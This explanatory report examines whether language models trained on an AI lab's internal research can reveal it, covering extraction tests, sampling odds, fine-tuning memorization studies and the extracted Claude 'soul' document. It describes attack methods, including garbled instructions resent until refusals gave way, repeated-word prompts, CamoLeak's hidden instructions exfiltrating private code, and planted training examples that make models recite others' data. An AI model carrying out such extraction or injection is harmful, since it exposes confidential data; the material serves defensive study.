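# Whether AI models trained on a lab's own research can reveal it

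## Internal research models and the ways they could reveal a lab's work

While developing models, an AI lab builds up a private record of source code, experiment logs, design documents, and messages between researchers. Because this record is mostly text, the lab can train a language model on it, hoping the model will learn the company's tools and past results and be more useful to the people building its successor. An internal research model is one that a lab uses for its own research and has trained partly on its own unpublished work. The record it trains on is the lab's internal corpus.

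Language models can repeat some of their training data, or reveal it without repeating it. A lab that trains a model on its secrets stores part of them in a form that nobody can read directly, then lets people query the model. Nearly all the evidence on what models reveal comes from models trained on other material, such as public web pages or planted test strings, so how far each finding applies to research secrets has to be judged separately.

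### How a model takes in text

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. It computes the probabilities using numbers called weights. A large model has many billions of weights, stored in a set of files, and anyone who has the files can run, alter and inspect the model.

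Training sets the values of the weights. The developer takes a real passage, finds the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty of −log₂ *p*. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the right token and grows as *p* falls. An algorithm then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the process repeats with more text.

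Suppose an internal settings file contains the line "warmup: 3100", and the model at first gives that number (treated as a single token) a probability of one in a thousand, for a penalty of about 10 bits. If training raises the probability to one half, the penalty drops to 1 bit, and the model will complete the line correctly about half the time when shown its start. Learning a useful general pattern, such as how these files are usually laid out, lowers the penalty in the same way as learning a private number. Whether a real model would learn a line this well when it appears only once or twice in the training data is an empirical question.

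Developers train models in phases. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, which starts from random weights and uses text, often trillions of tokens of it, much of it from public web pages, books and code. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for instance to make it follow instructions or improve at one company's programming tasks. A lab could add its internal corpus in either phase. The corpus would be a tiny fraction of the pretraining data but might be most of the fine-tuning data.

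Instead of training a model on its research, a lab can use retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights. When someone asks a question, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. The documents stay in ordinary storage, so the lab can check who is asking before fetching any of them. It can't check access document by document for research the model was trained on, because the weights don't record which document each piece of knowledge came from.

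### What labs have disclosed about training on their own work

A model can't learn a company's internal libraries and build tools from public code. Finished code also doesn't show the steps that led to it, such as failed builds and changes made after a reviewer's complaint. Google is the best-documented example of a company that trains models on this kind of internal data. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, described logs that the company had curated over many years, covering small code edits, build outcomes, the edits that fixed broken builds, code reviews and the changes made in response. Google turned these logs into training examples labelled by task, under the name DIDACT, so that a model could learn to resolve a reviewer's comment or repair a build.

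Chandra and Tabachnyk reported that their colleagues at Google accepted 37% of the code completions they saw, and that AI completion supplied half of all code characters, excluding pasted text. They attributed the gains to larger models, better selection of the model's input, and tuning on records of which suggestions engineers had accepted, rejected or corrected. The figures therefore don't isolate what the internal data contributed, although they called data from engineers' daily activity essential to model quality. They also said that Google was "doubling down" on combining its Gemini models with the same data.

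By then the press had already found one such model. *Google quietly launches internal AI model named 'Goose'* (Langley, 2024), a Business Insider article, drew on leaked documents about an employee-only descendant of Gemini, which one document described as "trained on the sum total of 25 years of engineering expertise at Google". Goose could answer questions about Google's own technologies and write code for its internal systems. It could take in 28,000 tokens at a time, which is a few thousand lines of code at most. Its knowledge of those 25 years of engineering therefore had to be stored in its weights or supplied a few files at a time, and the leaked wording suggests it was stored in the weights. Google did not respond to Langley's request for comment, and he could not establish how well the model worked.

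In April 2026 the technology publication The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google was putting more emphasis on models trained on its internal code. Three outlets relayed the report, and they agree that Google can't release these models but could use them to help build models that it does release. They differ on why it can't release them. The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic* says the obstacle is that Google's code looks very different from the public code on which general coding agents train. According to heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*, the obstacle is that the models contain trade secrets. McNamee's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* gives no reason. Only heise's account, which is second-hand, implies that Google itself thinks the weights contain something worth protecting.

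None of this shows how much material from the people who build Gemini went into the training data. The logs come from Google's software engineers generally. A model could learn the company's conventions for naming variables without learning an unpublished method for training models, and the public accounts don't show whether Google's model has learned any such method.

In April 2026 Meta told US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications, along with occasional snapshots of their screens, to train agents that use computers the way people do. In Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which carried the Reuters report, a Meta spokesman promised safeguards for "sensitive content" without specifying what the company would leave out. Meta wanted examples of people choosing from dropdown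 menus, but a snapshot of a researcher's screen also captures any design document open on it, so the programme could collect research secrets unintentionally.

The programme ran into trouble before anyone could learn what a model would make of the data. Washenko (2026), in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, reported on 22 June that Meta was halting it after sensitive data became visible to the whole company. Mathur (2026), in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*, added, relaying Business Insider, that a Meta engineer had discovered the exposure, that it included private conversations, and that more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against the tracking. As of mid-September the suspension stood, and Meta had not said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings. The leak came from the stored data, with no model involved. (A training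 set is a pile of secrets in its own right, and someone has to guard it before the first training step.)

Labs have published far more about using models for research than about training models on that research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the company's research organisation, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day at list prices. OpenAI also relayed its staff's view that the agents excel at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. They could do this without having been trained on internal material, since an agent can read the relevant files while it works. OpenAI did not report there that it trains on the resulting transcripts, and press coverage since June 2026 appears to contain no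 report that it trains on its staff's code. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because companies disclose so little about their training data. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, was also describing use when he said in January that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-written, as McNamee recounted.

Heavy use of research agents does produce data a lab could train on, though. Each session leaves a transcript, which in a research organisation will contain internal code, experimental results and a researcher's corrections. Google has already tuned its code-completion models on records of corrections like these. A lab that did the same with its research agents would be training on its own research, even if nobody there thought of it that way.

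### What counts as a secret

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, gives the most careful account of what a lab has to lose. It defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems substantially better in a way developers care about, such as efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers both the idea and its implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets and public knowledge, unless someone has packaged the public knowledge into a proprietary implementation. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a lab one year behind only in its methods would need about three times the computing power to keep up. The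 RAND team consider some insights more valuable than any single stolen model, because a method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

An invented secret, the staged-training recipe, makes the definition easier to work with. No lab is known to use this recipe, and whether it would work doesn't matter here. It has three parts.

The first part is a configuration file of 12 lines. Nine lines set the data mix, the size of each weight adjustment and the number of passages per step for each of three training stages. The other three name a small set of mathematics problems kept out of training, the minimum improvement on them that counts as progress, and how many checks in a row must fall short before the next stage starts. The second part is the idea behind the file, which is to move to harder data when the model stops improving on the held-out problems rather than at a fixed point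 in training. The third is a failed approach. The lab first switched stages at fixed points, which worked on small models but then wasted months of computing on large ones.

These three parts are spread across 40 documents in the internal corpus. Some documents contain the full file, others argue about the idea in their writers' own words, and a few record the failed attempt. A model trained on all 40 could reveal one part without revealing the others. It could reproduce the file only through verbatim memorization, the ability to repeat a passage word for word or nearly so. It could express the idea in a sentence that none of the documents contain, which is conceptual leakage. It could also reveal the failure just by advising against fixed schedules, which would still save a rival those months.

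Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list properties that make an insight easier or harder to protect, and most of them make the recipe hard to protect. One is size. An insight that a person can remember is harder to guard than a system of tens of thousands of lines of code, and the recipe's central idea is short enough to say in one breath. Another is access, meaning how many people need the insight to do their jobs. Anyone who launches a training run needs the file. A third is the medium in which the insight is stored. The recipe exists as code, as documents and as knowledge in researchers' heads, and each can be stolen in a different way. If a model is trained on the corpus, its weights may contain the recipe too.

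The recipe does better on observability. Some methods are plain to anyone who uses the product, but an outsider who studied the finished model's behaviour would probably see no trace of when its training data changed. Training a model on the 40 documents could remove this advantage, because that model might be able to describe a method that leaves no visible mark on behaviour. The RAND team treat shelf life separately, together with how well an insight transfers to other systems, because these two affect an insight's value to a thief more than its security. Shelf life ends when the method falls out of date or somebody else discovers it. The recipe could reach that point within months, after which a leak would reveal nothing of value.

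Of the 44 routes to theft or leakage that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues catalogue, the closest to this subject is "Autocomplete and Code Assistant Leakage". A coding assistant that has trained on a company's whole codebase, or can search it, may suggest code from projects that the user has no permission to open. The report treats training and search together and gives two examples. In CamoLeak, a 2025 attack, hidden instructions made GitHub's Copilot Chat send out source code and passwords from private repositories that it could read directly. In research from 2021, attackers planted files in a code model's training data to make it suggest insecure code, but they extracted nothing from the model. The route is plausible, and the 20 experts RAND consulted around a May 2025 workshop were well placed to judge it, but the report contains no case of an assistant reciting a company's secret from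 memory.

### Who could learn it, and with what access

How much a model gives away depends on who is dealing with it. The least access is to answers only: a person types a question and reads the reply. Some systems also return token probabilities, which show how strongly the model favoured each word, including words it did not choose. For someone after the recipe's stall threshold this is a real advantage, because they can try several values and see which one the model finds least surprising, even if it would never have volunteered the number. The most access is to the weights. Intent varies as well. Somebody may set out to get the secret, or it may turn up unasked. (An agent that uploads a confidential file to a public site is a different problem, since it discloses by action and not by memory.)

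The nearest possible recipient of leaked information is an employee without clearance for the project. This person normally sees only the model's answers, though a lab's internal tools may well return probabilities too. An engineer on another team might learn the project's recipe by accident, when the assistant fills in its values in a configuration file they have started typing, or might suspect that the recipe exists and question the assistant to find it.

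How much an internal research model can reveal to employees depends on how well the lab separates its projects. If everyone can already read everything, a model trained on all of it tells them little that they couldn't look up. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said that anybody at OpenAI with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI responded, in the version carried by UA.News as *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls. Where a lab does restrict access between projects, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the central principle of protecting insights, a model can reveal research to employees who couldn't otherwise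 see it. One fine-tuning run across all the projects could undo much of that separation.

The same Reuters report describes an insider who allegedly used an internal AI assistant, though to find documents and not to draw on a model's memory. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, which remains an allegation. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool meant for employees to find internal documentation on executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

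A more distant recipient is a member of the public who uses a released descendant of the internal model. The descendant might be the internal model after more training, or a separate model trained on its outputs, a process called distillation. The reports about Google give some reason to think such recipients exist, since they describe internal-code models as a help in building public ones. They don't say how the internal models helped, though, and only some kinds of help could pass on a secret. If Google only learned from the internal models which training methods work, nothing in their weights need reach the public. Outside users get the descendant's answers, sometimes with token probabilities, and they get the whole model if the lab publishes its weights. Of the very many outside users, a few will be rivals who probe on purpose. Many more will ask ordinary questions about training a model,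 and one of them could receive the recipe's idea as helpful advice and never learn that it came from inside a lab.

A thief who steals the model's weights to learn about the lab's research is in a much stronger position than someone who can only query the model through the lab. The lab cannot limit or log the thief's questions or filter the model's replies. The thief can calculate the probability the model assigns to any text, train it further to remove its tendency to refuse, and examine its internal computations. But the thief may not know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of a staged-training recipe has to discover that it exists before trying to extract it.

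The last kind of recipient only reads the model's finished text, and cannot choose the question or see the model's probabilities. Models now write code that companies publish, along with documentation and emails to customers, and people outside the company read all of this. Suppose the lab has its internal research model work on open-source training software, and the model picks default settings for a new feature. If those are the settings in the lab's recipe, publishing the code reveals them. This disclosure is inadvertent, and the lab may have no way of noticing it, because the employee who approved the code may not have had clearance for the recipe and would see only sensible defaults.

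## Word-for-word recall: what a trained model can be made to repeat

The configuration file is the only part of the staged-training recipe that has to be reproduced exactly to be useful. Anyone can paraphrase the idea and the warning about fixed schedules, but one wrong number in the file makes it a different recipe. For the file, then, it matters whether a model will repeat text from its training data, how many tries that takes, and whether the person asking can tell a true copy from an invented one.

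### Memorization and extraction

Researchers distinguish memorization from extraction. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, says a model has memorized a passage if its weights store it in some form, and extraction happens when the model reproduces the passage while generating text. A model may therefore have memorized passages that nobody has extracted. Because nobody can read a passage directly from the weights, researchers mostly measure memorization by attempting extraction, so their figures are lower bounds on how much a model has memorized.

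In the standard test, the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it writes the other 50 (about 37 words) exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) call this discoverable extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. The test doesn't help a thief who lacks the text, but it suits a lab well because the lab can test every document in its internal corpus. An engineer who types the first three lines of the recipe's file and lets an assistant fill in the rest is unintentionally running the same test.

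Extractable memorization, as *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) defines it, is training data that an attacker can efficiently obtain by querying the model with no prior knowledge of the training set. A passage can be discoverable and still be out of a stranger's reach, because the stranger doesn't know how it begins. (Papers aren't consistent about these words. A much-used definition from 2022 calls a string "extractable" if the model completes it from its true opening, which is what Hayes and colleagues call discoverable.)

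### One attempt or many

The standard test allows one attempt, and the model always picks the most likely next token, a method called greedy sampling. Most products pick at random from among the likely tokens instead, so a user who asks the same thing twice can get two different answers. Hayes and colleagues therefore count attempts. If one attempt produces the passage with probability *p*, it misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent attempts all miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of getting the passage at least once is

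1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that *p* is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn, so finding *p* doesn't require thousands of attempts.

Suppose the engineer has typed the opening lines of the recipe's file and 60 tokens remain. Fifty-seven are predictable layout and common values, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99. The other three are the settings that make the recipe unusual. For each, the model gives the true value a probability of 0.3 and a more conventional value a higher one. Greedy sampling picks the conventional values every time, so under the standard test the file counts as not memorized. Random sampling produces the true file with probability 0.99⁵⁷ × 0.3³, or about 1.5%. Ten attempts give a 14% chance of at least one perfect copy, and 196 attempts give 95%. If the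 model had learned the three settings less well, at 0.05 each, a single attempt would succeed about once in 14,000 tries.

Hayes and colleagues found a real case like this in Pythia 12B, an open research model. Greedy sampling matched the first 36 tokens of the continuation. The model ranked the true 37th token second, so greedy sampling chose a different token and never returned to the original text. Random sampling among the 40 most likely tokens produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time, or about once every six attempts. By the formula, 17 attempts would produce it at least once 95% of the time. Reports that rely on the greedy test, including many by model developers, therefore understate what a user could extract with repeated attempts.

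A lab can limit the number of attempts, at least for people who reach the model through its own systems. Hayes and colleagues suggest deciding how many queries an attacker could make and ensuring that extraction takes more. But 196 queries isn't many for an employee who uses an assistant all day, and someone who has stolen the weights can make as many as they like.

The bigger problem for the attacker is telling which copies are correct, because 196 attempts at the recipe yield about three correct copies and 193 defective ones. Someone who extracts a card number can check whether it works, but checking a training configuration means paying for a training run.

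### From GPT-2 to whole books

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by querying it. In 2022, Carlini and others measured what makes this easier. They found, as Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) summarize in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, that memorization grows with the size of the model, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and the length of the prompt. A lab's internal research model is likely to be large, and its agents work with long inputs full of internal files, so model size and prompt length both increase the lab's risk. Repetition is the factor the lab can reduce, by removing duplicate passages before training.

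*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr et al., 2023) showed that much of the apparent safety of chat products was superficial. These products had seemed safer because developers train them to answer questions rather than continue whatever text they receive. Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly until it stopped behaving like an assistant and sometimes emitted training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, which recounts the work, reports that it did so at 150 times the normal rate. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of passages they had obtained this way, it seldom completed them, probably because of its training as an assistant.

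The standard test missed most of those passages even though the weights held them, so a lab that ran only that test on its internal assistant could be falsely reassured. But Nasr and colleagues' trick didn't work on other models, and the text it recovered appeared to come from the pretraining data, not the smaller fine-tuning dataset.

Later work moved from passages to whole books. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues extracted the full text of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta has published. They gave the model only a short opening from the book, but they had full control over how it chose its tokens, which users of commercial products don't have.

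Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried the same thing on four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They gave each system the opening sentence or so of a book with an instruction to continue it exactly, then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the team sent randomly garbled versions of the instruction until one worked. In the *Harry Potter* runs, this took 258 tries for Claude and 5,179 for GPT-4.1.

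The team scored each run by the share of the book that came back in order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. For *Harry Potter*, the best runs recovered 95.8% from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. Claude produced nearly the whole text of four books. But most runs on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less. Newer models have since replaced all four systems. The developers had 90 days' notice before the team published, and the procedure still worked on some of the four systems when that period ended.

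Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Cooper's earlier work had found heavily memorized in Llama. Copies of these books are in several datasets that developers commonly use for pretraining, and people also quote *Harry Potter* all over the web. The books show how much text a model can memorize, and that a product's refusals may not stop it from repeating that text. But a lab's experiment log isn't copied or quoted so widely, so the books are a poor guide to how much of it a model would retain.

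### Models fine-tuned on a smaller body of data

Salerno and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of a lab fine-tuning a model on its own research. They used the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, an open family of code models with public training data. They fine-tuned each version for three passes over 20,000 Java files from public repositories whose licences had kept them out of StarCoder2's pretraining data. Then they gave the model 100 tokens from a file and checked whether greedy sampling reproduced the next 50 exactly. They also ran this test on the model before fine-tuning. Any passage it could already complete must have been predictable or have reached it some other way.

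For the 15-billion-parameter model, the results depended heavily on how often a passage occurred in the fine-tuning data:

| Copies of the passage | Completed before fine-tuning | Completed after fine-tuning | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 7.5% | 5.2 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 35.2% | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.7% | 54.4% | 41.7 |
| 4 or more | 30.0% | 60.9% | 30.9 |

A lab should worry about the step from one copy to two. If the recipe's file sits in one document out of 40, the model would probably not complete it in a single greedy attempt. If engineers have pasted it into three documents, as they often do, the odds on this evidence are about even. The comparison isn't exact, because code that turns up in many Java files is often boilerplate such as licence notices, which is why the untuned model could already complete 30% of the most repeated passages. But one greedy attempt is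 a mild test, for the reasons Hayes and colleagues gave, and a longer prompt helps the attacker. With 250 tokens of context instead of 100, the 15-billion-parameter model completed 89% of the most repeated passages, up from 61%, although the untuned model also improved, to about 41%.

Salerno and colleagues also sorted by hand the passages that occurred three times. The model completed 55% of those that were mainly dictionaries and similar blocks of stored values, compared with 39% of those that were program logic. A configuration file looks much more like the first kind. Blocks of stored values were also among the pretraining passages that the original models had memorized most often, and they were the slowest to be forgotten after fine-tuning.

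Fine-tuning reduced recall of pretraining text, which is the only result here that favours the lab. The 15-billion-parameter model completed 45.5% of a sample of repeated pretraining passages before fine-tuning and 15.5% after. A lab that pretrained a model on its corpus and then fine-tuned it on something else might see a similar drop, though further training can also bring back passages that a model seemed to have lost.

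In the StarCoder2 study, the effect of model size depended on how many copies of a passage were in the fine-tuning data. For passages with four or more copies, the smallest model gained 36.8 points and the largest 30.9. For passages with one, two or three copies, the largest model gained the most. Salerno and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models are more prone to reveal their fine-tuning data is therefore somewhat doubtful. Most of what a lab would want to hide has one to three copies, so the finding gives no reason to think a big research model is safer.

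In the StarCoder2 test, the attacker has the text just before the secret. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li and Wang, 2025) tests models trained on pairs of instructions and responses. Here the attacker instead knows all or part of either the instruction or the response, wants the other, and can see token probabilities. Li and Wang first tried the simplest attack, sending the instruction and reading the reply. In 10,000 such queries to a 7-billion-parameter model, no reply exactly matched the training response, usually because the two differed early on. If the training response starts with the first word of a program and the model starts with "Here's", the text that follows will differ too.

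Li and Wang then repeated the test, correcting any wrong token before the model predicted the next one. In a sample of 100 queries, the model chose the correct next token 83% of the time, which they take to mean that it had kept its fine-tuning data. But some of those tokens were predictable even to a model that had never seen the responses, and they don't report how often such a model would be right.

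The method finds points where the fine-tuned model had low confidence in its next token, continues from the second most likely token at each, and compares the resulting texts with those of a model without the fine-tuning. It beat plain querying by about 10% on average, measured by overlap with the original text. On coding tasks with the full instruction known, the overlap score rose from 0.651 to 0.676, where 1 is a perfect match. This gain is modest, given that the attacker already has the instruction from each training pair and access to the model's probabilities.

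An attacker may know only the subject of the training data. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned four models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 5,040 mathematics or coding problems each. They then asked each model for questions on each of about 400 topics, averaging 100 replies per topic. They had drawn up the list of topics without looking at the training problems. Their attacker sees only the model's text, not its probabilities.

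For one model, Qwen2.5-14B, the replies contained near-verbatim copies of 0.04% of the training problems before fine-tuning and 2.38% after. Someone who knew only that the data concerned mathematics therefore recovered about 120 of the 5,040 problems from the fine-tuned model. This is probably the closest published equivalent to an employee asking an internal model, topic by topic, how the lab does things.

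Furukawa and Oprea mainly studied an attacker who can also plant examples in the training data. Each planted example pairs a request for a question on some topic with a problem on that topic. This trains the model to answer such requests with problems from its training data, including problems other people contributed. Fifty planted examples raised the share recovered from Qwen2.5-14B to 8.84%, and a hundred gave 8.44%, so planting more didn't help there. The effect varied widely across models and datasets. In the weakest case, a smaller Qwen model trained on a different set of problems, a hundred planted examples raised the rate only from 1.19% to 1.28%. The best filter they tried caught 39% of the planted examples. In a lab this attack would need an insider, but any employee whose notes go into the internal corpus could attempt it, and the notes would look like ordinary work.

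The people who obtained secrets in these studies were all trying to get them. Rabin, McGregor and Judd (2025), in *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation*, measured accidental disclosure separately from deliberate extraction, using two versions of OLMo, an open model with public training data. They searched the code in that data for email addresses, phone numbers and secret keys. To imitate an attacker, they showed the model the code around one of these items, asked for the missing piece, and counted only the correct item. To imitate an ordinary user, they gave it standard programming exercises and checked the answers for any of the items.

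With one attempt per prompt, at most 0.63% of the attacker's prompts succeeded, and at most 0.05% of ordinary prompts revealed something sensitive. For the newer model, ten attempts per prompt raised the attacker's rate to 2.41%. If every item were equally easy to extract, the rate would have been about 6%, so it looks as though a few items come out easily and most don't come out at all. At a rate of 0.05%, a million ordinary requests would produce 500 unrequested disclosures.

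The newer version of OLMo disclosed less to ordinary users than the older one but more to attackers. Its training data contained fewer email addresses and keys but 69% more phone numbers. A lab that tested only ordinary use could wrongly conclude that the newer version was safer. Rabin and colleagues could count accidental disclosures only because keys and email addresses have a recognisable form. The same scan would miss a detail of the training recipe, such as an unusual threshold in a settings file, because it has no such form.

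### The internal document inside Claude Opus 4.5

These experiments use planted or public data. In late 2025 a member of the public got a real internal document out of a commercial model. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a user named Richard Weiss was trying to obtain its system message, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation. Models often invent parts of that message when asked for it. According to Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, this one sometimes included a section called "soul_overview", which struck Weiss as rather specific for an invention. He regenerated the response ten times and found a single difference, a dropped parenthetical. (In Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model's 'Soul'* the ten copies are identical, which is slightly stronger than what Weiss wrote.)

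The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reports that Weiss then ran several instances of the model and assembled the document from their combined output. The document was about 14,000 tokens, or 11,000 words, long and described how the model should behave and think of itself. Reddit users also got snippets with the same wording. Weiss concluded that the text was in the model's weights and not in its system message.

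Amanda Askell, a philosopher on Anthropic's technical staff, confirmed in early December that the text was "based on a real document" on which Anthropic had trained Claude, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the output its developers want. She added that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, but most were "pretty faithful". *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the document in January 2026, at more than 35,000 tokens. The difference in length between the published document and the extracted text doesn't show how much Weiss missed, because Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document.

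Someone with no inside knowledge recovered thousands of words of a company's unpublished document from a product the company was selling. This is evidence that training data can be extracted from models outside laboratory conditions.

This case may still be a poor guide to how well a model would recall a research note it saw a few times, because Anthropic wanted the model to absorb this document. Askell did not say how often the document appeared in training, but the phrase "including in supervised learning" suggests that the company used it in more than one way. Claude had even picked up the staff's nickname for it, so the nickname was probably in the training data as well. The document was also easier to elicit because it is about Claude. A question about Claude's instructions leads towards it, whereas no ordinary question leads to line 7 of a settings file. For text that a model saw in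 a single fine-tuning document, the StarCoder2 figure of 7.5% is a better starting point, though that figure is for 50 tokens, with the preceding text supplied.

However, how different the two cases are depends partly on the lab. If it rewrites its most important methods into a training handbook, generates exercises from the handbook and trains the model on them until it has learned them well, those methods get something like the treatment Anthropic gave this document. A lab that wants its internal research model to be good at the lab's own work has good reason to do that.

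### Telling memory from invention

Weiss generated the text repeatedly to check whether the model had memorized it or was making it up. If a model invents 11,000 words with some randomness in its choices, its next attempt should differ in thousands of places, so ten nearly identical copies suggest that it memorized the text. The check fails if the model always picks its most likely token, because invented text would then also come out the same every time. The dropped parenthetical is mild evidence against this, since it suggests that the outputs could vary and mostly didn't.

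Academic researchers use the length of the match instead. Cooper gives the field's minimum as 50 tokens in a row, because chance or common phrasing can't plausibly explain a longer match. Ahmed and colleagues set a higher minimum of 100 words because they didn't have the training data of the four systems they tested.

Lower thresholds let in coincidental matches, as Li and Wang's results show. They sent their fine-tuned model 10,000 prompts modelled on Nasr and colleagues' repeated-word prompts, and counted any reply that shared 25 tokens in a row with the fine-tuning data. The automatic check flagged 3.22% of replies. When Li and Wang read the matches, they found no real recoveries, and over three-quarters of the matches resembled the lists of numbered answers at the end of multiple-choice questions.

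Cooper criticizes *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported recovering up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book from models fine-tuned on other books. For each excerpt, the model received a summary about half as long and produced 100 replies. A word in the book counted as memorized if it fell within any run of five words that also appeared in any of the replies. For a book of 300 excerpts, that means 30,000 replies, or roughly a hundred times as much text as the book, and a phrase like "two cups on the table" will turn up in that much fiction whether or not the model was trained on the novel. The summary may also contain the wording that the model is supposed to recall. Cooper accepts that the longest matches in the paper, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. He has a stake in the matter because he co-authored the competing measurements, but readers can easily check his complaint that the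 paper lacks a control, and it is a hard one to answer.

A control model is trained in the same way but without the secret. Salerno and colleagues used the untuned StarCoder2 as a rough control, and without it they would have overestimated fine-tuning's effect on the most repeated passages by a factor of two. Furukawa and Oprea also compared their model with the version before fine-tuning and found that almost none of the 2.38% was there already.

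For the staged-training recipe, the control is the only one of these checks that works well. The file is longer than 50 tokens, but the settings that matter take up only three, and a long match on the rest doesn't show whether those three are right. Repetition can also mislead. In the example above, the model preferred a conventional value for each unusual setting, so an attacker who took the majority answer from 196 attempts would get a consistent file with all three settings wrong. If the model had learned the true values better, the majority would be right, but the attacker would see the same agreement. For the control, the attacker puts the same question to public models that never saw the lab's corpus. If they give the same numbers, the numbers are probably common practice, and if only the lab's model gives them, they probably came from the lab.

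## Leakage of ideas without the original wording

Conceptual leakage occurs when a model reveals an idea it learned in training without repeating the text it learned from. If a model explained the central idea of the staged-training recipe in its own words, a test that looks for 50 matching tokens would find no leak, even though a rival who read the answer would learn the part of the secret that is easiest to use elsewhere.

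*Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) calls much the same thing semantic leakage, and defines it as risks to information that is "conceptual rather than literal". In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) describe a scenario in which a company fine-tunes a model on its internal documents, including pay policies that only the HR department may read. An employee in another department then asks an ordinary question and gets the policy back in paraphrase. They give no figure for how often this happens.

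Membership inference reveals much less, because it only tests whether a model trained on a document that the tester already has. The usual method is to check whether the model gives the document's wording unusually high probabilities. A rival with a stolen copy of the recipe could confirm that the lab had trained on it, but would learn nothing new about the recipe. An outsider can sometimes also find out the general subject of the training data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) did this using only text generated by fine-tuned models, and identified the subject correctly in about 64% of 36 runs. (LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on to its weights, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning.) With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 78%.

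Independent rediscovery is harder to distinguish from leakage, because the recipient sees the same words either way. A capable model that has read only public papers might, for example, suggest moving to harder data when progress stalls. *Reconstruction* (2026) is a benchmark of this ability, in which a model sees the titles and abstracts of work that came out before a certain paper and has to propose that paper's idea. Because a model may have trained on the paper itself, the benchmark reports match rates separately for papers that appeared before and after each model's knowledge cutoff.

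### Measuring leakage against a control model

A control model shows how often a model would come up with the idea without having seen the secret. The measure of conceptual leakage is a subtraction:

leakage = P(trained model states the idea) − P(control model states the idea),

where both models get the same question. Suppose a lab asks each model 200 times how to decide when to move training on to harder data. The trained model gives the recipe's rule in 60 replies and the control model gives it in 20. The leakage is 30% − 10%, or 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8 points for samples of this size.

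The result depends heavily on the question. If the lab asks whether it helps to switch when held-out scores stall, both models may agree nearly every time, and the difference almost disappears. An attacker will look for the question that separates the models most, so the lab should try many and pay attention to the worst one. (It should then repeat that question with fresh replies, because the largest of many noisy differences is usually partly luck.)

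This measure adapts one that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, devised for text. Their score for a training document *x* is

mem(*x*) = average accuracy on *x* of models trained with *x* − average accuracy on *x* of models trained without it.

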